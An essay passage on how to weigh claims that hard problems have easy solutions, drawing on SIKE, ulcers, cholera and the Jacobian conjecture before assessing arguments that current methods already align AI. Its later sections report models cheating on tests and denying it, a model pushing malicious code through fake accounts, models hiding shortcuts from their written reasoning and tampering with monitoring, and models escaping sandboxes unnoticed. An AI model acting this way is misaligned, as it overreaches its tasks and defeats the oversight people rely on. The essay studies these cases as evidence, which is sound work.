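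Quanta Magazine's *‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* (2022) explains the idea with a huge network in which every point is an elliptic curve, a kind of equation. Two people start at the same point, take secret walks through the network and publish where they end up. Each then repeats their own walk from the other's endpoint. Both arrive at the same place, which serves as their secret key. An eavesdropper knows the published endpoints but supposedly can't work out the routes. But the method only works if both people also publish some extra information about their walks.

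SIKE's designers claimed to have a solution already, not that secure encryption was easy. Their solution was convenient because it was the most compact scheme that NIST was considering, though it was slower than most. According to Microsoft's *Post-Quantum Cryptography Team SIDH / SIKE*, the project included staff from Microsoft, Amazon, Texas Instruments and several universities. NIST also had a reason to hope that SIKE was secure, because it wanted standards that relied on different kinds of mathematics, so that one discovery could not break them all.

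In *The Case for SIKE* (2021), Costello, a member of the team, admits to "a strong partisan bias" but makes a good argument. Nobody had improved the best attack on the underlying problem in ten years, whereas the problems behind several older and more famous schemes had all lost some of their security in their first decade. Later analysis had suggested that SIKE was harder to break than its designers first thought, so they had made its keys smaller. There was also a $50,000 prize for breaking a reduced version.

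Some experts were still uneasy. A NIST researcher had said that the problem was relatively new, and the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein had said that its newness scared him. Others disliked that the scheme published extra information, which researchers had already used to attack variants of it. Costello knew of these attacks but considered the extra information a success.

NIST moved SIKE into the contest's fourth round on 5 July 2022, according to Castryck and Decru (2023), in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*. On 30 July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru announced that they had broken it. Their program defeated the lowest security level in 62 minutes and the highest in just under a day. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, reports that it solved the $50,000 challenge in less than five minutes. The attack used the extra published information and a theorem that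 Ernst Kani had proved in 1997, fourteen years before anyone proposed the scheme. Decru had set out to build on the method, but once he and Castryck saw that Kani's theorem applied, they had an attack within a day or two.

SIKE's record of surviving attacks was weaker evidence of its security than it seemed, because the strength of such evidence depends on who has been trying to break the scheme. Suppose a secure scheme always survives ten years of attacks, and an insecure one survives 10% of the time. Surviving then has a likelihood ratio of 10, and someone who began at even odds should be 91% confident that the scheme is secure. But if an insecure scheme would survive half the time, the ratio is only 2 and the confidence only 67%. Costello had noted that far fewer people understood SIKE's mathematics than the mathematics of its main rivals. He saw this as an obstacle to its adoption, but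 it was also a reason to think that a flaw could stay hidden for a long time.

NIST then dropped SIKE. Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2025) report in *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* that attempts to repair it either did not work or had weaknesses of their own. The contest had worked as intended, because researchers broke SIKE before it became a standard. Jao told Quanta Magazine that he was disappointed, "but also, at least it got broken now".

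### How often SIKE's rivals failed

SIKE is famous because it failed so suddenly. To find out how unusual its failure was, Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, checked which of the 69 schemes that NIST accepted as complete entries in 2017 had been broken by November 2023. He counted a scheme as broken if someone had published an attack on its smallest version that was clearly easier than searching for the key of AES-128, a standard cipher. When an attack's difficulty was uncertain, he counted the scheme as unbroken.

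| Group of entries | Number | Broken by November 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken at the end of the first round | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Of those 48, chosen by NIST for the second round | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Of those 48, not chosen | 20 | 2 | 10% |

Experts designed these schemes and knew that other experts would attack them, yet almost half failed within six years. Surviving the first round, which lasted about a year, was some evidence of security, but a quarter of the survivors failed in the next five years. The true rates could be higher, since some of the remaining schemes may have undiscovered flaws.

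NIST's selection did not seem to help. Bernstein calculates that a random choice of 28 from the 48 schemes would have had less than a 1% chance of doing so badly. This calculation treats the failures as independent, which he acknowledges they were not. One set of attacks broke four of the ten schemes and another broke two, so the ten failures came from only six lines of attack. Bernstein suggests that NIST may have favoured fast schemes that were less secure. Researchers may instead have worked harder to break the schemes NIST chose, in which case some of the others only look safer.

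Bernstein was an entrant and is a persistent critic of NIST, so readers might discount his explanation of its choices. His count needs little discount, because he names each broken scheme and the attack that broke it. The count also includes every entry, while a list of famous cases would include only the memorable ones.

A reader could use the count as a rough prior for similar claims, in which experts propose a solution and other experts spend a year trying to break it. That prior would be at most 75%, the share of first-round survivors that nobody had broken by 2023. This is below the 90% confidence the funder in the earlier example needed before dropping alignment research. Most arguments that alignment is easy have not faced a year of organised attack.

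### A bacterium that causes ulcers

In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, began noticing curved bacteria in samples from inflamed stomachs. Barry Marshall, a young doctor at the same hospital, joined him in 1981. They came to believe that the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, caused most ulcers of the stomach and duodenum, the first part of the intestine. If so, a short course of antibiotics could cure a disease that often kept recurring throughout a patient's life.

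In 1984, Marshall and Warren reported in the Lancet that, in a study of 100 patients, they had found the bacteria in almost all of those with ulcers. Many specialists were unconvinced. They thought that stomach acid killed bacteria, and in the 1950s an American doctor had examined samples from more than 1,000 patients without finding any, probably because his stain did not show them well. Acid already seemed to explain ulcers, since drugs that reduced it healed them, at least for a while. Many people also carried the bacteria without having ulcers, so perhaps the bacteria merely settled in tissue that was already damaged.

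Some of those who resisted the discovery had an interest in rejecting it. Drugs that reduced stomach acid were among the best-selling medicines in the world, partly because patients had to keep taking them, and specialists had built their careers on the older explanation. Marshall and Warren had an interest too, since a discovery of this size would make them famous.

In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria and developed an inflamed stomach within days. He did not get an ulcer, and he was only one person, so the experiment did not prove his case, though people often say it did. He, Warren and their colleagues published far better evidence in 1988, from a trial of 100 patients who had both the bacteria and a duodenal ulcer. Neither the patients nor the doctors who assessed them knew who had received the antibiotic. Among patients whose ulcers had healed, the ulcer returned within a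 year in 84% of those who still had the bacteria and 21% of those who did not.

In 1994 a panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for patients with ulcers and the infection, twelve years after Marshall and Warren first grew the bacteria. The two men won a Nobel Prize in 2005. The physician Kimball Atwood has argued that the story of doctors stubbornly resisting the idea is largely a myth, and that specialists changed their minds about as fast as good evidence appeared. This seems mostly right. Their doubts before 1988 were reasonable because they had no trial to rely on.

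### A drink for cholera

Cholera can drain so much water and salt from the body that a person dies within hours. By the 1960s doctors could save almost every patient with a drip into a vein, but most people who caught the disease lived far from a clinic with enough sterile fluid. A few researchers claimed that patients could replace most of what they lost by drinking water with the right amounts of sugar and salt. The gut absorbs glucose and sodium together, and water follows them, even during cholera.

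Nobody could make a fortune from sugar and salt, so the researchers had less to gain from this claim than most inventors do. Doctors still resisted it. They had learned to rest the gut of a patient with severe diarrhoea, and the drip worked well wherever it was available. Hospitals in rich countries had the equipment and staff for drips and could often charge more for them. The evidence was also mixed. Hemendra Nath Chatterjee reported good results with an oral solution in Calcutta in 1953 but had no comparison group. When the US Navy researcher Robert Phillips tried one in the Philippines in the early 1960s, several patients died, apparently because the mixture was too concentrated.

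In 1968 David Nalin and Richard Cash tested a better recipe in Dhaka, matching how much patients drank to how much fluid they lost. Patients who drank it needed about 80% less intravenous fluid. Three years later, during the war that created Bangladesh, the doctor Dilip Mahalanabis was running short of intravenous fluid in a refugee camp in India. His staff mixed the ingredients in drums and let relatives give the drink to patients. The death rate among the camp's cholera patients fell from around 30% to under 4%.

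This was not a randomised trial, and other conditions in the camp may have changed. But the drop was very large and fast, and it fitted the physiology and the results from Dhaka. It also showed that the treatment worked outside a research ward, in a muddy camp with untrained helpers. By the end of the 1970s WHO was promoting oral rehydration around the world, though many doctors in rich countries still preferred drips long after that.

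### A counterexample that anyone can check

A polynomial map turns one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or squeezes the space around each point. If the determinant is never zero, two different points that are close enough together can't end up in the same place. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, was that this would then be true of any two points, however far apart, so the map could always be run backwards. Aragon's *One Tiny Map* describes 87 years of partial results, failed proofs and famous retractions.

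Levent Alpöge announced on 20 July 2026 that the conjecture was false. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, he works at Anthropic and found the counterexample with the company's model Fable 5. It takes three numbers x, y and z and produces these three:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

A reader can check half of the result by hand. The formulas send both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map cannot be reversed. For the second point, for example, the last formula gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. The other half is checking that the determinant is −2 everywhere, which takes a longer but routine calculation.

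Anthropic gains from publicity about what its models can do, so Alpöge had an obvious interest in the result, but this made no difference because others could check it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the map with the proof-checking program Isabelle in an entry dated the day of the announcement, and others did the same in Lean, a rival program. Aragon describes telling an AI model about the counterexample, which the model rejected, partly because people constantly claim to have solved famous problems. Initial doubt was sensible for that reason, but a few minutes of arithmetic were enough to overcome it.

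The counterexample was easy to check but not easy to find. Terence Tao (2026) explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* why a blind search would probably have failed. For a map of this degree, the determinant can have up to 1,299 terms that vary from point to point, all of which must cancel. Each of the map's three polynomials has at most 120 coefficients to adjust, so the conditions far outnumber the coefficients.

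Mathematicians could explain the map better once they had it. Multiplying an expression of the form az + bw by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three factors of the form az + bw, and any of them could have been the original expression. Three different starting pairs therefore give the same cubic, just as three different points lead to (−1/4, 0, 0) in Alpöge's example. Tao still had no completely satisfying geometric reason why one crucial step works out so neatly. The conjecture remains open for maps with two variables.

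### What people could have seen at the time

Each success had a decisive and fairly easy test, although it sometimes took years for anyone to run it. Doctors could remove the bacteria and see whether the ulcers came back. Cholera patients who drank the solution recovered or died within days. Anyone could put three points into a formula. Supporters of the malaria campaign had no such test, because they could only find out whether a worldwide campaign would work by attempting one.

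| Case | Could a cheap test settle it? | Did something adapt? | How far were the tests from real use? | Time until people knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | No | Yes, mosquitoes and parasites | Far: a few favourable regions against most of the tropics | 14 years |
| Computer vision | Yes, by trying it | No | Far: plain blocks against ordinary scenes | One summer |
| SIKE | It could show failure but not success | Yes, human attackers | Far: known attacks against unknown ones | 11 years |
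| Ulcers | Yes, a one-year trial | Slowly, the bacteria | Close: real patients in both | 12 years |
| Cholera | Yes, within days | No | Some distance, which the refugee camp closed | 3 years after the Dhaka trial |
| Jacobian conjecture | Yes, within minutes | No | None | The same day |

When an easy solution can be tested with few resources, a mistake does less harm, because people learn of it before they have given up the alternatives. The solution is no more likely to work, as the MIT students found. The time it takes to learn whether a solution works is a poor guide on its own, since it took almost as long to confirm that bacteria caused ulcers as to admit that the malaria campaign had failed.

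SIKE and the Jacobian conjecture are similar cases, although the table separates them. In both, experts believed a claim about every possible example, either that no attack works or that no map of this kind sends two points to the same place. They had searched for years without finding an exception, and then a single exception proved them wrong. The counterexample to the conjecture counts as an easy success only because it refuted a general claim, which is much easier than proving the conjecture would have been.

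DDT and SIKE both had to work against something that could respond to them. DDT killed susceptible mosquitoes and left resistant ones to breed, so the more widely people sprayed, the faster resistance spread. Early success was therefore weak evidence of later success. Oral rehydration replaces what a cholera patient has lost and does not attack the bacterium, so the bacterium gains nothing by becoming resistant to it. The ulcer case falls in between. *Helicobacter* has become resistant to some antibiotics, and doctors in many countries have had to change the treatment, but the finding that it causes ulcers still holds.

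In all three failures, people knew in advance that the tests differed from real use, but assumed they could overcome the difference. Everyone at the 1955 assembly could see that the trials had not covered tropical Africa. Papert's group knew a brick on a plain background was easier to recognise than a cup on a crowded desk. Cryptographers knew they had tried only the attacks they could think of.

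### Why famous cases give no base rate

Three of these six solutions worked, but this does not mean that half of all easy solutions work. Historians and journalists remember the cases that ended dramatically. A writer who picks three famous successes and three famous failures will find a 50% success rate whether the true rate is 5% or 95%.

People who defend an unpopular idea often mention Marshall and Warren, but seldom the two chemists who announced in 1989 that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Those chemists also had a simple experiment that experts doubted, and they were wrong. To find out how often doubted outsiders are right, someone would have to list their claims before knowing the results, as Bernstein could do with the contest entries and as the studies of project budgets did with forecasts.

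The features in the table could also reflect hindsight. A feature that has nothing to do with success, and has a 50% chance of being present in each case, still has a 1 in 32 chance of perfectly separating three failures from three successes. A writer who considers 30 such features has a 61% chance of finding at least one that fits perfectly. The cases alone therefore give little reason to believe that cheap tests or adapting opponents matter.

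The better reason to rely on these features is that we can explain how each one works. A decisive test lets readers check a claim without trusting its author. Past results are less informative about future ones when an opponent adapts, and results from easy conditions are less informative about hard conditions. These explanations would hold even if the six cases had turned out differently. We can use them to decide what to ask about a new claim, but not to calculate the probability that it is true.

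### What alignment has in common with each group

Like the claim that SIKE was secure, the claim that present methods are enough is general. One clear failure would refute it, but passing any number of tests wouldn't prove it, because a model could still fail the next one. The opposite claim is easier to establish, because a single well-documented case of a model deceiving its developers would show that the methods used on that model had failed. So only pessimists can hope for something like Alpöge's counterexample.

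An optimist can answer that alignment doesn't have to be perfect. Doctors adopted oral rehydration because it sharply reduced deaths, even though it does not save every patient. Developers can likewise measure how often a model misbehaves, as Anthropic's staff did when they almost eliminated blackmail in tests. This is a good answer as long as people can survive the remaining failures and learn from them. People disagree about whether that will still be true of systems much more capable than humans. If one serious failure could be irreversible, the standard should be closer to the one for encryption.

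People also disagree about whether alignment involves an opponent that adapts. Training changes a model until it scores well, and a pessimist can compare this to spraying mosquitoes with DDT. If developers penalise the bad behaviour they detect, the bad behaviour they can't detect may survive, as DDT-resistant mosquitoes did. A sufficiently capable model might also try to avoid detection deliberately, as a human attacker would. An optimist can compare training to breeding dogs. Breeders choose which animals reproduce, and after many generations dogs really are friendlier than wolves, even when no one is watching. Either could be right, depending on how closely what developers reward matches what they want. Reading a model's internal computations might help to show which comparison is right, but that is part of the hard work of alignment.

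Alignment tests also differ from the conditions that matter most, because the systems that cause the greatest concern do not exist yet. The malaria trials had a similar limit, since they covered the easier regions. But the gap may be easier to cross for alignment, because each new model is usually only somewhat more capable than the last. Oral rehydration spread in steps of this kind, from a research ward to a refugee camp and then to people's homes. If there are ten steps between today's models and far more capable ones, and present methods have a 95% chance of still working after each step, they have about a 60% chance of working all the way. That estimate is too pessimistic if developers notice each failure and can repair it before going further, but it may be too optimistic if a failure at one step could hide the failures at the next.

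All three successes depended on research. Warren found the bacteria because he was studying inflamed stomachs closely, and the recipe for oral rehydration came from years of work on how the gut absorbs salt. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture fits in three lines, but mathematicians needed 87 years and a very capable AI model to find it. Even if an argument that alignment has a simple solution is right, it may therefore be a poor reason to stop looking for that solution. The malaria campaign, by contrast, treated research as unnecessary, and when the mosquitoes adapted, it had few specialists left who could suggest an alternative.

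## The argument that current methods already produce aligned AI

Garriga-Alonso was less certain than the planners of the malaria campaign. He began his November 2025 post by admitting that he was not fully convinced, and he invited readers to attack its weak points. His case has five main premises:

1. During pre-training, when a model learns to predict a huge amount of human writing, it learns what people value.
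2. Later training easily steers the model towards acting on those values.
3. Models write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning is mostly honest and shows no plotting.
4. When a model misbehaves, developers can correct the fault in the next version.
5. Each aligned model can help people oversee and align its successor.

Hubinger agrees with much of this. He thinks current models are quite well aligned. But he also thinks that nobody has yet had to oversee a system smarter than people, and that a misaligned model could corrupt the research on its successor. He and Garriga-Alonso argued about this in November 2025, before most of the current evidence on the premises existed.

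### Whether learning human values was ever the hard part

Some researchers used to doubt that AI could learn human values at all. According to Transformer, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun debated the question in 2019. At the time, many leading systems learned by trial and error. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself, which taught it nothing about what people care about. Today's chatbots are first trained on human writing, and their answers to everyday moral questions show that they have learned a lot about what people care about.

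In 2023 Matthew Barnett, then at the research group Epoch, argued that GPT-4's ability to judge which outcomes people would accept should count against some of the field's pessimists. He thought MIRI's writers had expected it to be very hard to give a machine a usable way to make such judgments. In one of Yudkowsky's early examples, a wish-granting machine asked to get your mother out of a burning building does so by blowing the building up. Barnett argued that GPT-4 could already judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. He concluded that this one part of alignment had turned out easier than MIRI expected, not that alignment as a whole was easy.

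Yudkowsky and others at MIRI replied that they had always expected a capable AI to understand what people want, and that the hard part was making it care.

Earlier writing supports them, at least for the field as a whole. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an AI that understands what its makers meant but pursues the goal they gave it. The alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote in *Alignment By Default* (2020) that the hard part was pointing to human values, not learning them. Neural networks often develop a simple internal signal for trees, although nobody has defined a tree for them. Wentworth thought there was about a 70% chance that systems built to predict the world would represent human values in a similarly simple way. If they did, he gave only a 10–20% chance that later training would make a system act on those values rather than on whatever its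 trainers happened to reward. He put the overall chance of alignment by this route at about 10%. Even if models have now learned human values in the way he hoped, his estimate rises only to 10–20%.

GPT-4's understanding should count against the pessimists only to the extent that their theory made it less likely than a more optimistic theory did. If their theory gave it a 50% chance and the optimistic theory gave it 95%, the odds shift toward the optimistic theory by a factor of 1.9. Garriga-Alonso has stronger examples. He says the pessimists' theory predicted that AI would pass through the range of human ability in minutes and would behave like a ruthless optimiser, and neither has happened. Hubinger has also lowered his estimate of the chance that pre-training by itself will produce a model with coherent harmful goals, from 5–10% to 1–5%.

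Experts still disagree widely about how much of human morality the models have absorbed. Hubinger wrote that he would find it hard to choose between what Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, would want after long reflection and what a typical person would want. Yudkowsky replied that the model had come no more than a millionth of the way.

### How easily training steers a model

A model can know what people want and still not do it. Garriga-Alonso cites several experiments as evidence that this is fairly easy to fix. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had a ChatGPT model play a stock trader under pressure to make money, and the model traded on an illegal tip. Garriga-Alonso thinks the model had inferred that its managers wanted the trade but also wanted to be able to deny it. When the instructions strongly discouraged such behaviour, it almost disappeared. In another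 study, Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave trained a model against a detector that looks for signs of lying in the model's internal activity. The model's lying rate fell from 25% to 5%. The model did not learn to fool the detector, even though Cundy and Gleave never updated the detector during training.

Garriga-Alonso also wrote that models know when they are cheating on a task and will admit it if you ask. Later tests contradict this. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

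A more serious failure happened in July 2026, when AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 an exercise in retrieving protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had real internet access and its cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) says that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

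*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

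This is the gap between knowing and caring that MIRI described, so it weakens the premise that steering is easy. But Mythos 5 seems to have been trying too hard to finish the exercise, not pursuing a secret aim of its own, so the case is better evidence that models overreach than that they plot.

Hubinger expects models to become harder to steer as companies train them on longer tasks. For instance, if developers reward a model for running a business profitably over many months, they also reward it for gathering money and influence and for keeping itself running. He thought companies had done little of this training by late 2025, and he put the chance that it would lead to catastrophe below 50%. Garriga-Alonso replied that models start out thinking so much like humans that turning them into power-seekers would take far more pressure than training applies. Neither could point to a direct test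 of these claims.

### What the visible reasoning shows

The easiest objection to Garriga-Alonso is that present models behave well only because they are too weak to take over the world. He replies that they are also too weak to hide a plot in their written reasoning, unless someone trains them to, and that nobody has seen them planning a takeover.

Before he wrote this, researchers had already warned that such evidence might not last. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called monitoring a model's written reasoning a promising but imperfect and possibly fragile way to catch misbehaviour. Hubinger objected more specifically that monitoring works best when a model has to write out its reasoning to solve the problem, and some sabotage needs very little thought. A model could spoil an experiment by changing a plus to a minus in the code.

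Models have since become able to do more without writing out their reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a December report for AISI, found that many of the properties that make models observable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The main figures appear in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Earlier models could solve maths problems without showing any working if the problems would take a strong competition student up to about six minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved ones that would take about 40 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving things out of their reasoning on request, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

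Google found that training can accidentally teach a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty for taking shortcuts had mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). This happened in a small training run that Google did not use for any product. During the run, words about cheating became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, but signs of cheating in its answers rose by 26%. The share of its cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to about 36.4%. In a similar run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start.

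Garriga-Alonso allowed for this with his "unless", but he seems to have had deliberate training in mind. If it can also happen by mistake, developers have to check for it, and they may not have the right test. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test did not exist yet.

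This makes the absence of visible plots less reassuring, though it doesn't show that models are plotting. Suppose a reader starts at even odds that a model is aligned, and an aligned model's reasoning looks innocent 95% of the time. If a plotting model could look innocent only 20% of the time, innocent reasoning has a likelihood ratio of 4.75 and raises the reader's confidence that the model is aligned to 83%. If a plotting model could look innocent 60% of the time, the ratio is about 1.6 and confidence rises to only 61%.

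Written reasoning still helps reveal misbehavior. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own activity and to weaken the monitoring of work inside the company, but they were open about this in their reasoning. METR found no evidence that they had succeeded in altering that reasoning.

### Whether each version corrects the last

Garriga-Alonso compares AI to bridges. When a bridge falls, engineers learn from it and build the next one better. He thinks developers can recover from many failures because progress is gradual and new models are too expensive for one to suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

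The aftermath of the Mythos 5 incident gives this some support, since a failure seems to have been followed by improvement. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, and newer models behaved better.

But a model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested, and AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the newer models improved because of their training or because they noticed the tests. 凤凰网 reports that in 96% of runs of one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2, a later version, considered whether it was being evaluated. If a model with that level of suspicion never broke the rules when it suspected a test, it could break them in 75% of the remaining runs and still break them in only 3% of runs overall. That is an extreme case, since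 a model can wonder whether it is being tested without changing its behaviour.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a more relevant measure. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to judge whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. It had done so in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for the older Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. This is a serious omission, because such an estimate would help to show whether newer models are really better or only more alert to tests.

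Not every new version is an improvement. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested it in simulated cybersecurity exercises with its cyber safeguards off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked forbidden targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 had. So developers can correct faults, but those faults may return in a more capable model.

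Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, takes a similarly mixed view in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026). He thinks models become more aligned on several measures as they become more capable, but not fast enough to keep up with the growing harm they could do. He says developers still have not fully solved dishonesty, cheating on tasks or vulnerability to attack. A fault rate that was acceptable in a chatbot may be far too high in a system that runs a company's computers.

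### Whether each model can oversee the next

Garriga-Alonso hopes that much stronger systems can be aligned in small steps. He argues that if model N is aligned, it can help people align model N+1, which is only slightly smarter, and so on. He compares this to proof by induction, in which a mathematician proves the first case and then shows that each case leads to the next. He thinks Claude 3 Opus is a good enough first case. To support the step from one model to the next, he cites an experiment in which people with little expertise successfully supervised a stronger, misaligned model with the help of AI assistants.

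Critics replied that people and AI systems had different strengths in that experiment, so each could catch what the other missed. Once AI is better than people at every part of the task, people may add very little. Garriga-Alonso answered that what matters is whether people with a strong, aligned assistant can supervise an even stronger AI, and that the results so far are encouraging.

Hubinger calls this the main hope and gives it a reasonable chance. His biggest worry is that companies will use each model to design the next. A misaligned model that couldn't take over the world itself could still make its successor share its goals instead of its developers' goals, and leave the takeover to the successor. Unlike the steps of a proof by induction, which are certain once proved, a step in this chain could fail undetected and spoil every later one.

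The two also disagree about how big each step is. METR measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, which has grown exponentially. If successive models can handle tasks of one, two, four and eight hours, the gap between one model and the next grows from one hour to four, although the task length doubles each time. Hubinger takes the growing gap as a sign that oversight will get harder. Garriga-Alonso compares task length to sound pressure, which can double many times while the sound seems to get louder only at a steady rate. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that an index based on many capability tests has risen in a straight line.

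The answer depends on how often one model catches faults in the next, stronger one, which no choice of units can settle. Developers could measure this directly by planting faults in the stronger model. Hubinger added that Anthropic still relied heavily on people reading transcripts to find problems. Garriga-Alonso accepted that this should lower confidence in his view.

Barak thinks human supervision alone can no longer keep models safe. He thinks alignment has still kept improving because models show little sign of scheming or colluding, so they can monitor one another. He calls this perhaps the most important good news on AI safety so far. He also warns that if models began to scheme, developers would struggle even to measure how aligned the models were.

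AISI's December results make this good news less secure. AISI told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are environments meant to limit what a model can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off refused in 64% of runs. In the rest, it escaped without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It therefore escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor still caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated actions. Because the models were told to escape, the test shows whether they could, not whether they would choose to. But a chain of models overseeing models needs monitors that keep up with the models they watch, and the newer model evaded this monitor more often than earlier models did.

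### What the authors gain and what readers can check

Garriga-Alonso had mixed motives and no product to sell, so a b of about 0.1 seems fair for him, slightly below the range for authors with a direct financial interest. Dalrymple had even less reason to lower his estimate, because he runs a publicly funded programme to develop AI safeguards, which is easier to justify when the danger looks large.

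Dalrymple's change of mind was nevertheless very large. Going from 40–50% to 5–8% cuts the odds of extinction by a factor of about 8 to 19. A reader who set b at 0.1 could not cut the odds by a factor of 19 on his word alone, because no argument they took on trust could have a ratio above 10. His estimate also rests partly on evidence that readers have already considered. According to Transformer, he became more optimistic partly because current models are more aligned than he expected. That is also Garriga-Alonso's main reason, so their two opinions together should count for little more than one.

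Barnett later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, and he now gains if people worry less about alignment. But he made his argument about human values two years before co-founding the company, so his stake in it can't explain the argument. MIRI also had an interest in that dispute, since its reputation depends partly on whether its early predictions were right.

Barak and Hubinger both work on alignment at AI companies, and their conclusions suit their jobs. Both think present models are fairly good, which helps their companies, and that much research remains to be done, which helps them as researchers. Barak also thinks a pause in AI development would be impractical. Their interests are a reason to discount both arguments somewhat, but not to think either is wrong. Hubinger first wrote his essay for colleagues at Anthropic, so he is less likely to have written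 it to reassure or alarm the public.

How far to trust each report depends partly on what its publisher gains from it. Google gains nothing from announcing that one of its models learned to cheat silently, so readers can take that result almost at face value. Anthropic gains if people credit its training for the better behaviour of newer models, so someone outside the company should test that explanation. AISI has no model to sell, but as a government body that studies AI risks, it may get funding more easily when those risks look serious.

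The five premises differ a good deal in how far readers have to rely on the author.

| Premise | Effect of the 2026 evidence | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Models learn human values from text | Consistent with it | Yes, by questioning any chatbot |
| Training easily steers them | Weakens it | Partly, by testing released models |
| Their reasoning shows no plotting | Makes it less reassuring | Only with access to the full reasoning |
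| Developers correct faults between versions | Mixed | Yes, if someone repeats the same test on each version |
| Each model helps oversee the next | Weakens it somewhat | Hardly, because most of it happens inside companies |

The premises that matter most for much stronger systems are the hardest to check, but the discount for Garriga-Alonso's motives is still small. Suppose his argument had a likelihood ratio of 4 in November 2025, the product of 2 for behaviour anyone could observe and 2 for claims about reasoning and oversight that readers had to take on trust. A reader who started at 20% would reach 50%. Setting b at 0.1 for the part taken on trust lowers this to about 47%. If the evidence from 2026 cuts the ratio for that part from 2 to 1.2, the reader ends at 38% even without any discount for bias. The 1.2 is a guess, but a reader would learn more from AISI's tests than from speculating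 about why Garriga-Alonso left the field.

### What "by default" takes for granted

People who say alignment will happen by default disagree about how much work the default includes. When Wentworth gave it a 10% chance, he imagined researchers trying whatever seemed to work in practice. A reader of Garriga-Alonso's post put the chance at about 40%, but counted hundreds of very smart people working day and night on practical techniques as part of the default.

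In *AI Alignment is the Default*, the economics writer Nicholas Decker argues that alignment research is just research on making AI more capable. He compares it to aviation safety, where engineers fix one cause of crashes after another without a grand theory, and he sees no point in working out how to stop flying saucers from crashing before anyone has built one. One of his readers objected that when training makes a model behave better, developers can't tell whether they have changed its goals or only taught it what they expect to see. A Google training run supports the objection. In that run, a penalty made the model's reasoning look more honest while its answers showed more signs of cheating.

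Garriga-Alonso's claim is much more modest than Decker's. He wrote in his post that developers should still do all the obvious things for alignment and watch for warning signs. In his reply to Hubinger, he said alignment was going well partly because Anthropic's researchers were doing a great job. He thought they should carry on and everyone else should do something different. He said that if everybody quit, "we'd be in terrible shape".

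So he thinks the field already has enough people, but he doesn't think hard alignment work is unnecessary. Some of the work he wants to continue, such as building lie detectors that read a model's internal activity, goes beyond the training and testing that companies would do anyway to sell a product. A funder who fully accepted his view could turn down a proposal to double the number of alignment researchers, but would have no reason to close the existing teams.

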